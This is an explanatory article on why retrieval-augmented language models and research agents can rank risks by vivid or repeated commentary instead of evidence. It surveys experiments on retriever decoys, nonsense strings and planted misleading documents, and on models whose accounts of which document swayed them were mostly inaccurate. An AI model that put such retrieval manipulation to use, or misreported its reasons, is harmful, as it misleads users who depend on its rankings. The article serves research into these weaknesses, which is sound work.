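# Why retrieval-augmented language models can be swayed by unsupported commentary when ranking risks

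## How a retrieval system ranks risks, and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model then draws on them to answer. A deep research agent extends this method by using a model to plan searches, read documents over many steps and write a cited report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the commercial versions.

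People use these systems to ask which hazards a city should prepare for or which threats a company should insure against. The answer is usually a ranking, which depends on the documents the search retrieves and how much weight the system gives each one. Some documents contain records and calculations, while others are unsupported commentary, meaning text that asserts or dramatises a conclusion without data, a checkable source or a stated method. Fluent commentary may influence the ranking as much as an analysis of the records does, or more.

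### From question to ranking

Suppose officials in a port city ask which of three dangers should come first in next year's budget: a flood, a cyberattack on the city's computers, or an attack that disables the flood barrier during a storm. The system turns their question into search queries. The wording of these queries matters, because "catastrophic attack on flood barrier" and "annual flood losses in port cities" will bring back different kinds of text. A component called a retriever then scores passages in a collection for relevance and keeps the best few. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) divided Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each and reported that 20 to 100 passages are usually kept. A sound analysis that just misses the cutoff has no influence on the answer. The selected passages are added to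 the model's input, and the model writes a ranking from them.

A deep research agent repeats this process many times. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, while a fetch returns a whole page, so the agent often decides whether to open a document from a headline and a line or two of text. When the agent stops, it writes its report from the pages it has gathered, which may be too few if it stopped early. One error that Yu and colleagues catalogue is "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias", in which the sources disagree, the agent does not check them against each other, and the report relies on whichever source came early or stood out.

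No step in the sequence requires the model to estimate how likely any risk is. It may do so while writing, or it may just put the risks in an order that reads well.

### What the relevance score measures

In dense retrieval, a neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A common score for the match between a question and a document is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

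cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the document's. The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Karpukhin and colleagues used only the top line, which gives the same score when every embedding has length 1. This method can better connect a question about a "bad guy" to a passage about a "villain" than keyword matching can. On a set of real Google queries, it put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword method.

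As a simplified example, suppose an embedding has just two entries, one for how much a text concerns disaster and one for how much it concerns city finances. The officials' question and an essay about a flooded, bankrupt city both have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), so the essay scores 1.00. A table of past flood losses has the embedding (0.28, 0.96) and scores 0.80, so it ranks below the essay. These scores would be the same even if every figure in the table were correct and the essayist had made everything up, because the formula uses only the two embeddings and has no term for truth, sample size or the origin of a number.

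An encoder could in principle learn to favour the marks of careful work, if its training rewarded them. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs on questions that each came with one relevant passage, p⁺, and several irrelevant ones, p⁻, and minimised

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

where sim is the similarity score. The quantity L falls as the relevant passage pulls ahead of the others. For several of their datasets, "relevant" meant the highest keyword match that contained the known answer. With trivia questions that gives relevance a loose tie to correctness. "Which risk is greatest?" has no known answer to look for, so even the loose tie is gone.

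Even for plain factual questions, a retriever's score is only weakly tied to whether a document contains the answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents, one containing the answer and the other a short, repetitive decoy without it. When the query asked for the publisher of a video game, retrievers ranked a text that repeated the game's title three times above one that named the publisher. When decoys combined several such features, even the best retrievers ranked the document with the answer first less than 10% of the time. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) found that strings of meaningless characters, tuned to a query, usually outscored the best relevant passage. Both tests used artificial documents, so they show that useless text can score highly but provide little evidence of how often ordinary web pages exploit this weakness.

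Some designers have responded by adding a term for source credibility. *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that an unreliable source can overlap heavily with a claim. In *RAVE* (2025), a system for detecting checkable claims, the score is 0.6 times relevance plus 0.4 times the credibility of the website. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against misinformation in RAG, assigns trust by type of site, with 0.80 for government and academic addresses, 0.70 for major news, 0.50 for commercial sites and 0.20 for forums. These weights rate the publisher and don't assess the argument. Under the *MIRAGE* rules, a speculative column in a major newspaper would get 0.70, and an insurer's loss tables on a commercial site would get 0.50. If the column and a data analysis are on the same site, they get the same credibility score, so relevance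 again determines which ranks higher.

### Probability times loss

What should the ranking depend on? The usual starting point defines the size of a risk as its expected loss: the probability of the event multiplied by the loss if it happens. For the port city, with invented figures:

| Danger | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 2% | $50m | $1m |
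| Cyberattack | 10% | $5m | $0.5m |
| Barrier disabled during a storm | 0.01% | $500m | $0.05m |

Suppose the search also returns an essay that describes the barrier scenario in detail, including flooded streets and dark hospitals, but contains nothing about how likely it is. The essay gives no reason to move the scenario up, though a reader who ranks by vividness would put it first. To match the flood's expected loss, the scenario would need a probability of 0.2%, twenty times the figure in the table. Even good evidence that the loss would be $1bn rather than $500m would raise the scenario's expected loss only to $0.1m, leaving it last.

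Rules other than expected loss are also defensible. If a $500m loss would bankrupt a city, the city has grounds to give that scenario extra weight. How to treat ruinous losses is a choice that officials can state and debate, but they still need to know how probable the scenario is.

Expert opinion can also enter a ranking openly. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) examines a list of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The blended ranking gives expert votes three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents one quarter, and 16,000 random draws show how stable each risk's position is. Two methods of blending put the top two risks in different orders, so the analysis reports them as joint leaders. Readers who think the expert votes count for too much can change the weight and see how the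 ranking changes, which they can't do with a paragraph of confident prose.

### Coherence and analytical validity

Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together and read as one account, whether or not the account is true. Analytical validity is whether a conclusion follows from evidence that bears on it, by a sound method. Here are two invented passages about the port city. The first is coherent:

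> The city faces no greater danger than someone seizing the network that controls its flood barrier. The barrier is run from a single control room, which depends on that one network. Whoever controls the network during a storm can let the city flood, while the operators watch the water rise on their screens, unable to intervene.

The other is clumsy:

> City records show one flood in fifty years, which cost about $50m at today's prices. Insurers' files show one serious cyberattack in ten years, which cost $5m. That gives a 2% yearly chance of a flood and a 10% yearly chance of a cyberattack, with expected losses of $1m and $0.5m a year, so the flood ranks first. Each estimate is based on only one event, which is little evidence. There are no records about barrier failures on file.

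Every sentence in the coherent passage except the last could be true. The last does not follow, because nothing before it gives the danger's probability or compares it with any other danger. The clumsy passage starts from base rates, which are how often each kind of event happens before anyone considers the details of a case. Its conclusion is shaky, since one more cyberattack in the files would make the two dangers equal, but it rests on relevant evidence, and a reader can see how shaky it is.

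A fact-checker might find nothing to correct in the coherent passage, so it helps to distinguish false claims, unsupported claims and reasoned speculation, which discussions of misinformation often confuse. A false claim conflicts with the record, as when a text says "the city has flooded every year this decade" but it has flooded once in fifty years. An unsupported claim, such as "insiders expect an attack on the barrier within five years", may be true, but the text gives no way of telling. Reasoned speculation deals with events that have no record. An analyst might put the chance that an intruder gains control of the barrier in a given year at 5%, the chance of a flood-level storm in that year at 2%, and the chance that the intruder strikes during the storm and the crews cannot close the gates by hand at 10%. Multiplied together, these give the 0.01% in the table. All three are guesses,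 but a critic can challenge each one separately, for example by pointing out that a patient intruder would wait for the storm. Speculation of this kind can therefore be legitimate evidence where no better exists.

Academic writing about risk also mixes measured risks with asserted ones. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how AI assistants affect people other than their users, counted 118 instances of risk in the literature. In 94 of them, the study's own evidence supported the risk. The other 24 came from the study's framing, discussion or conceptual analysis. The review notes that these categories record where the support came from but don't measure how strong it is.

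### Why dramatic dangers fill the text

People misjudge risks in a way that resembles how models might fail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic in 1973, in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students and members of a civic group which cause of death was more common in each of 106 pairs. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose stroke, and on average they judged accidents to be about 25 times as frequent. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants about the biases and asked them to avoid them, but this did not help.

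News coverage over-represents violent deaths and under-represents deaths from disease. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020) summarises a study of two American newspapers from 1975, which found every form of disease under-reported and violent or catastrophic deaths over-reported. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, reports that for 1999 to 2020 the researcher Calvin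 Isch counted one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

Stories may also persuade better than other arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) used a trained classifier to score 963,253 of the forum's comments from 2013 to 2015 for how much each one told a story. A rise of one standard deviation in that score was associated with 57% higher odds of a delta, after allowing for the comment's length and differences between users. The data are observational, and commenters who tell stories may also know the subject better. Two earlier analyses of the forum found weaker effects. There is roughly one delta for every hundred comments, so most comments that tell a story don't earn one.

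The skew extends beyond newspapers. People write down what is unusual and leave out what everyone already knows, so the frequency of an event in text is a poor guide to its frequency in the world. Linguists call this reporting bias. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five early models. The models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher", but they were less reliable in preferring a nanny who tutors a boy to a boy who tutors a nanny. The paper offers reporting bias as one explanation, since unlikely events appear too often in text while impossible ones hardly appear at all.

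Today's models are far more capable than those five, and a current one may well have learned the mortality tables. Retrieval can still bring back the skew, because a search for "greatest dangers" draws on whatever people chose to write about. If it returns ten articles about one danger and one about another, the difference reflects what interested writers, and all ten may trace back to a single event. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* warns against reading its own counts as a measure of how often the risks occur, partly because one study could supply several of them.

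It is less clear whether models also pick up the human shortcut itself. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found systematic biases in three models, all now well behind the leading ones. Instructions meant to counter the biases worked for some kinds but backfired for errors of judgement such as neglect of base rates, where accuracy fell by 4.4%. This is similar to how participants could not correct themselves when told to, but a drop of that size in older models is weak evidence for a general rule.

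### What experiments have tested

A direct experiment would ask a model to rank the same set of dangers while varying whether it sees speculative articles or data analyses about them. No published study appears to have done this, but existing work tests parts of the question.

| Experiment | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Conflicting passages on a yes-or-no question | Which features of a passage change a model's answer |
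| Medical studies of unequal quality | Whether models discount weak evidence |
| Product descriptions with the same facts, presented differently | Whether presentation alone can move a ranking |
| Forecasts made with and without news articles | What coverage does to a probability |
| Estimates of AI extinction risk from 241 models | How models answer when there is no track record |
| A short summary set against the underlying records | Which of the two a model relies on when they disagree |
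| False conclusions presented as papers, news, blogs and posts | Whether the style of a document lends weight to its conclusion |

The product experiments are the closest in form to risk ranking because their output is a ranking, but shoppers' preferences have no correct order, whereas risks can be ranked by expected loss. The medical experiments have a better standard of evidence, but they cover treatments rather than dangers.

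## Conflicting passages: what changes a model's yes-or-no answer

A search on a disputed question returns pages that contradict each other, and a model that has to answer yes or no must side with some of them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examines which features of a page determine the model's answer. Its example is whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, causes cancer. One page reports an observational study that found a 13% higher cancer risk among heavy consumers of sweeteners. Another quotes trade associations attacking a cancer agency's plan to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. A careful reader would ask how good the study was and what the associations stand to lose, but it is not obvious that a model responds to such considerations.

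### Relevance against the marks of credibility

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write contentious questions, turned each into a positive and a negative statement, and searched Google for both. Two models labelled which side each page took, and the researchers kept only the pages where the labels agreed. They extracted the passage most relevant to the question from each page, about 365 words on average, and left out the page's web address and date. The dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages in the version for Meta's LLaMA-2 model.

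In each trial a model reads one passage for Yes and one for No, with the instruction to answer from those texts alone. The measure of how convincing a passage is, its win rate, is simple:

win rate = (pairings in which the model gives the passage's answer) / (all pairings with that passage)

Every passage in the analysis is paired with at least five conflicting passages, and each pair is shown in both orders because models may favour whichever text comes first. A passage paired with six others is therefore tested twelve times, and if the model's answer agrees with it in nine of those tests, its win rate is 75%. Neither the win rate nor the retriever's relevance score measures whether a passage is true.

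The researchers then edited the Yes passages in ten ways, mostly using the model Claude Instant. Four edits made a passage more relevant to the question: an opening line naming the question, extra keywords, a rewrite around the question, and an added sentence stating the answer. The other six changed style or signs of credibility. They added scientific references, background information or an author's contact details, or made the text sound more confident, more technical or more objective. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the style edits had no effect or lowered them. Among unedited passages, readability made no difference, but passages with embeddings more similar to the question's had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4, whose analysis used only 38 passages.

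The quality that helps a page get retrieved also helps it influence the model's answer. A dry table of flood losses may therefore be less likely to be retrieved than an essay on "the greatest danger facing port cities", and may have less influence on the answer if both are retrieved.

The experiment measured how the models responded to signs of credibility, so it doesn't show whether they ignored evidence. None of the ten edits gave a passage better evidence than it had before. For the reference edit, Claude Instant had to add scientific sources without changing the content, so the references supported nothing new, and some may have been invented. Ignoring such references is good behavior. The added background information had to be irrelevant to the question. The edit closest to unsupported commentary added a sentence asserting the passage's answer, such as that making bottled water does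 "in fact" use more water than the bottle holds. This helped a passage win, although it may only have made clear which side the passage was on.

The five models tested (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant) are several generations old. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how open-minded models are, also argues that the wording of ConflictingQA's prompts may strongly bias the answers. It cites Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that adding statistics and quotations to pages substantially raised their rank in model-powered search. That finding may be compatible with ConflictingQA's result, because a page can gain a prominent place in an answer without determining whether the answer is yes or no.

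The effect of confident wording is less clear. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes attempts to make one model abandon correct answers by placing misleading notes beside multiple-choice questions. Assertive wording added 16 percentage points to the error rate compared with hedged wording, and 27 points when the note also gave a false rationale. Wan and colleagues made web pages more confident, but pages that argue a side seldom hedge to begin with, so the edit may have changed little.

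### Ten documents instead of two

Real searches return more than one page per side. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) examines how a model responds to a whole group of documents. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents from Google searches, an average of 9.2 per question, split almost evenly between Yes and No. As in ConflictingQA, the model receives one passage from each document, without a web address or date.

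Naphade compares two probabilities. The prior is the probability the model gives to Yes before it sees any document, and the posterior is the same probability once the documents are in the input:

prior = P(Yes | question)

posterior = P(Yes | question, documents)

The mean probability that a model answers Yes is similar before and after it reads conflicting documents. It went from 0.681 to 0.688 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.640 to 0.641 in a Gemini 2.5 model. It rose more in Qwen3-32B, from 0.607 to 0.671, and in DeepSeek-R1-8B, from 0.551 to 0.629. These averages reveal little about how strongly a model resists changing its answer, because a model that fairly weighed evenly divided documents would also end near its starting point, and upward shifts on some questions cancel downward shifts on others.

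Naphade nonetheless concludes that larger models' answers shift less, but the evidence is thin. A curve fitted to ten models gives the average shift as 0.180 × x^(−0.097), where x is the model's size in billions of parameters. The curve accounts for less than half of the variation. It predicts a shift of about 0.12 for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the reported shift for Llama-3.1-70B in the main experiment is 0.0074, about one sixteenth of that.

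Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the pull of the prior more directly, in over ten million trials with twelve models. In their account, the odds a model finally gives to a proposed answer depend on its prior odds and on a push from the evidence:

log(final odds) = w × log(prior odds) + push

Bayes' rule gives the prior odds a weight of w = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found values between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their priors too little weight. Suppose a model puts the odds of a claim at 1 to 9. With w = 1, a document must multiply the odds by 9 to make the claim as likely as not. With w = 0.4, the prior odds count as about 1 to 2.4, so the document need only multiply them by about 2.4. Because w was still above zero, the models were more easily swayed toward claims they already rated as plausible. A false claim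 in a retrieved document is therefore more dangerous if the model already rates it as plausible.

### Does repetition persuade?

In GroupQA's flip test, Naphade took a random 200 questions and gave the models only documents that opposed their prior answer, up to ten per question. Naphade recorded whether the answer changed and how many documents that took. The documents were distinct in one condition and GPT-4o rewordings of a single document in the other.

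| Model | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, paraphrases | Documents per flip, distinct | Documents per flip, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in all four models. Naphade likens this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) recounts that Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 1977 with students who rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

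In the last two columns of the table, paraphrases took more documents per flip, even though they flipped more answers overall. Both results can hold because those columns count only the answers that flipped. Suppose distinct documents flip six answers out of ten, each at the first document, for an average of 1. If paraphrases flip the same six at the first document and one more at the eighth, they flip more answers, but their average is 2. Naphade's curves for Llama-3.1-70B fit this pattern. Distinct documents flip more answers when there are only one or two documents, and paraphrases flip more as documents are added.

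The paraphrased piles may also have been longer than the piles of distinct documents, which would have given them more chances to flip an answer. An average question has only four or five documents on each side, but GPT-4o can produce any number of rewordings. Its prose may also be smoother than raw web text. With 200 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points between two independent sets of runs. The margin is narrower here because the runs shared their questions, and all four gaps point the same way, but only the Gemini gap is comfortably larger than nine points. The flip test supports the claim that a long run of rewordings can change some answers that the available distinct documents do not, which is narrower than the claim that repetition persuades better.

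Repetition also had much less effect when the input already contained one document for each side. The models changed their answers less often, and for Llama-3.1-70B distinct documents became more effective than paraphrases, though paraphrases sometimes remained more effective in smaller models. Searching for both sides of a question therefore gives a system some protection. A search for "catastrophic attack on flood barrier" is more likely to fill the input with documents supporting one side.

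### Which document decided the answer

If a model could say which document had swayed it, a reader could go and check that document. Naphade tested this with a leave-one-out test, which removes one document and reruns the model to see how much the answer depended on it. The influence of document j is

influence(j) = | P(Yes | question, all documents) − P(Yes | question, all documents except j) |

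Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 0.70 when it has all the documents. Removing document 3 lowers the probability to 0.45 and changes the answer to No, while removing any other single document leaves it between 0.68 and 0.72. Document 3's influence, measured as the change in probability when it is removed, is therefore 0.25, and each other document's is at most 0.02. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would have the most impact if removed, then removed each one to check. The model's choice matched the measured result on only 26% of questions.

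Guessing would succeed about one time in nine, so the model's reports were better than chance. Some of the misses may be near-ties, because when several documents make the same point, removing any one of them changes little and the "decisive" document leads only slightly. The test would be more informative if it counted only questions where one document clearly stood out. Even so, a model's account of its own reasons is a poor substitute for removing the document and seeing how the answer changes. Wan and colleagues similarly asked models to rate single passages for credibility from one to five, and found little relation between the ratings and the passages' win rates.

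Measuring each document's influence from outside the model works better, at least in easy cases. In *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026), researchers planted a document designed to produce a wrong answer and computed an influence score for every document in the input. The planted document scored highest in 86% of cases. An ordinary speculative article, not written to fool a model, would probably be harder to identify.

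### Order and step-by-step reasoning

To test whether order matters, Naphade gave each model one document on each side and switched their positions. All four models were more likely to keep their prior answer when the document that agreed with it came first. In Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%, small compared with the effects of adding documents. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, found a similar effect in summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against) in all six possible orders. Summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, on a measure that compares word embeddings. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect.

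When Naphade told each model, after it had answered, to reason step by step about the evidence, the average probability of Yes moved by less than half a percentage point. Naphade concludes that reasoning merely rationalises an answer the model has already reached. But asking for reasoning after a first answer is most likely to produce rationalising, and shifts in opposite directions on single questions can cancel out in an average. The result therefore provides little evidence about a model that works through the documents before answering.

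### The labels nobody used

GroupQA could have been used to test directly whether good evidence sways a model more than bad evidence. The models that labelled which side each document took also graded the document's strength. They graded 1,413 documents strong, 2,319 medium and 11,326 weak. "Strong" meant that the document contained citations, data or expert testimony. Naphade considered the grades too subjective and left them out of the experiments.

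The study therefore cannot show whether a strong document influences the answer more than a weak one, or how many weak documents it takes to outweigh a strong one. The experiments don't fully support its claim that models rely on cues such as repetition and position "rather than evaluating evidentiary quality", because a model could be swayed by repetition and still give a strong document more weight than a weak one.

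Anyone running the missing comparison would need to match documents by the side they support, because 1,019 of those graded strong support Yes and only 394 support No. They would also need to check the grades, since one sample that the paper prints as weak evidence on the diamond industry is an entry from a list of references.

### Who is speaking

Both datasets hide where a passage came from, so neither can say whether a model trusts a government agency over a stranger on social media. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested exactly that on 13 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in a pair are identical except for one fact, such as the location of a headquarters, and both versions are equally plausible. The researchers then attributed each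 table to an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media account. The preference for the source of table A is the change in the probability of A's answer once the sources appear:

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If the model gives A's answer 50% without sources, and 60% when A comes from an agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

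Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. Within a type, all the models leaned towards newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Nothing in the tables settled the question, but most models picked an answer even when they could reply that it had none.

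The researchers then repeated the information from the less trusted source. When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, every model switched to the social media version, with an average change in preference of 33.90 points. Nearly all of this change came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second source. When one account supplied the same table twice, the change was 30.04 points. When both accounts appeared as joint sources of a single table, it was only 6.17 points, and the models stayed with the government version.

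This demonstrates the effect of repetition more clearly than GroupQA does, because the copies were exact and carried no new information. It is relevant to any search that returns ten articles rewritten from one press release. Instructing models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Further training worked better. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when government sources conflicted with unattributed text, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for government sources.

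When sources have real names instead of invented ones, a model's preference for a source can outweigh the text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably changed which articles the larger models chose, and telling the models not to be biased barely helped. Some of these preferences are sensible. In a separate test, models picked the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

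Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how often such preferences let a worse item win, using 12 newer models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it disfavoured, the worse item won 68% of the time in the median case. With the sites reversed, it won 2% of the time. Hiding the names of the sites weakened the preference.

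It is uncertain how far this carries over to contested facts. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, a header naming an authority clearly shifted the model's bias score, by 0.315, when the competing texts were identical. When the texts differed in wording, the shift was 0.153, and the margin of error included zero. The study used only 13 pairs of words, but it suggests that experiments with identical texts overstate the effect of labels on ordinary web pages. However, *Position Matters More Than Channel* reports that attributing a misleading note to an organiser or a professor, instead of to another participant, added about 10 points to the error rate, and about 25 when the note gave a rationale.

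### Knowing the better source and following it

A model might follow the wrong source because it cannot tell which is better, or because it can tell but doesn't use that knowledge in its answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separated these possibilities with 500 fictional scenarios in which observers disagree about a fact. In one test, one observer had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked each of 13 models which observer had the better record and, separately, which account to accept. Then they swapped the two records and measured how many answers changed.

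Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for this test, but the records imply a rough one. If there are only two possibilities, equally likely at the start, an observer who is right half the time adds no information, and the other observer's record gives odds of 7 to 1 that the better observer is right. A model that used the records would change sides nearly every time.

The table shows the change in answers, in percentage points, from this swap and three other manipulations. In the last column, a positive number means the model favoured the claim that came first in the text, and a negative number means it favoured the later one.

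| Model | Swapping the track records | Repeating a report | Separate observations instead of a shared one | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | −23.0 | 42.3 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 35.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 27.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 75.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 2.0 | 58.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | −7.0 | 20.0 | −8.2 |

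All six models identified the better observer at least 98% of the time. GPT-6 Sol's answer always agreed with the observer who had the better record, while the observers' records never affected Qwen3.8-27B's answer.

The results in the other columns qualify the findings from GroupQA. For every model in the table, whether two reports came from separate observations mattered more than whether one report appeared twice, and repetition moved GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 in opposite directions. The preference for earlier text isn't general either, since Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured the later text. These are short, simple scenarios in which it is clear who observed what. Web pages rarely indicate that their facts were copied from another page, so a model that discounts shared observations here may still miss them in a real search.

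Other experiments find the same gap between how models judge information and how they use it. Kawada and Kellis report that on one kind of logic problem, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it went on to adopt it in 93% to 100% of cases. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), which tests models on written summaries that conflict with figures and forecasts, found that models followed the most recent information more consistently than explicit statements about reliability.

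The gap can change with how the input presents the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source at the end of the input for Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the track records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points across all 500 scenarios. It reached 64.4 points when they set out the same facts as a ledger and added a general rule for weighing evidence that did not favour either answer. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect did not exceed 0.6 points under any of these treatments, although that model too could usually identify which observer had the better record.

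## Medical studies of unequal quality: do models discount the weak ones?

Medicine has better grades for evidence strength than the ones Naphade left out of the GroupQA experiments. Medical reviewers follow written rules for deciding how much a study should count, and they publish their reasons. Researchers can therefore give a model the same studies and check whether it reaches the reviewers' conclusion.

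### How reviewers weigh studies

In a systematic review, experts collect the studies on a question using a method they chose in advance, judge each study's quality and combine the results. Cochrane, an international non-profit network, publishes some of the most respected reviews, and national health agencies rely on its methods.

The strength of a study's evidence depends first on its design. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who were already taking the treatment, and those people may have been healthier to begin with. A case-control study starts with people who have the disease and compares their histories with those of people who don't. A common hierarchy puts reviews of several consistent trials at the top, followed by single trials,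 cohort studies, case-control studies and reports on a few patients. Expert opinion without a systematic review behind it comes last, and unsupported commentary would also rank at the bottom, if it were included at all.

A trial's risk of bias is the likelihood that its methods distorted the result. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the categories that Cochrane's reviewers use. Selection bias arises when the groups differ from the start, for example because doctors could guess which group the next patient would join. Performance bias arises when patients or staff behave differently because they know who is getting the treatment, and detection bias arises when the people measuring the outcome know who is getting it. Attrition bias comes from patients dropping out, and reporting bias from researchers publishing some outcomes and leaving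 out others. Two reviewers independently rate the risk in each category as low, high or unclear, write down their reasons and settle their disagreements. The rules are explicit enough to be presented as decision maps in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), which tests whether models apply them consistently.

Size matters too. Suppose four trials, with invented numbers, test whether a drug prevents deaths:

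| Trial | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Risk ratio | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial | 500 of 10,000 | 500 of 10,000 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Each of three small trials | 3 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 0.25 | 1% |

The risk ratio is the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. Each small trial is statistically significant on its own, so anyone who counts trials will see three votes to one for the drug. In the simplest method of pooling, reviewers instead weight each trial by its precision:

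weight = 1 / variance

variance = 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂

Here a and b are the numbers of deaths in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and the variance is that of the log risk ratio. The large trial has a variance of 0.0038 and a weight of 263. Each small trial has a variance of 0.377 and a weight of 2.7. The weighted average gives a risk ratio of 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, so the drug has no clear effect.

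This calculation assumes that all four trials measure the same effect. Methods that let the effect differ between trials give the small ones far more weight, but neither kind of formula accounts for whether the patients knew what they were taking. Reviewers therefore have to judge quality separately. They then use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in the combined result as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, the results disagree, the estimate is imprecise, or the patients or treatments differ from those in the review question.

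### Matching the reviewers' conclusions

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) compares models with reviewers using 284 questions based on the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. A model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, while "insufficient data" means there was too little to analyse.

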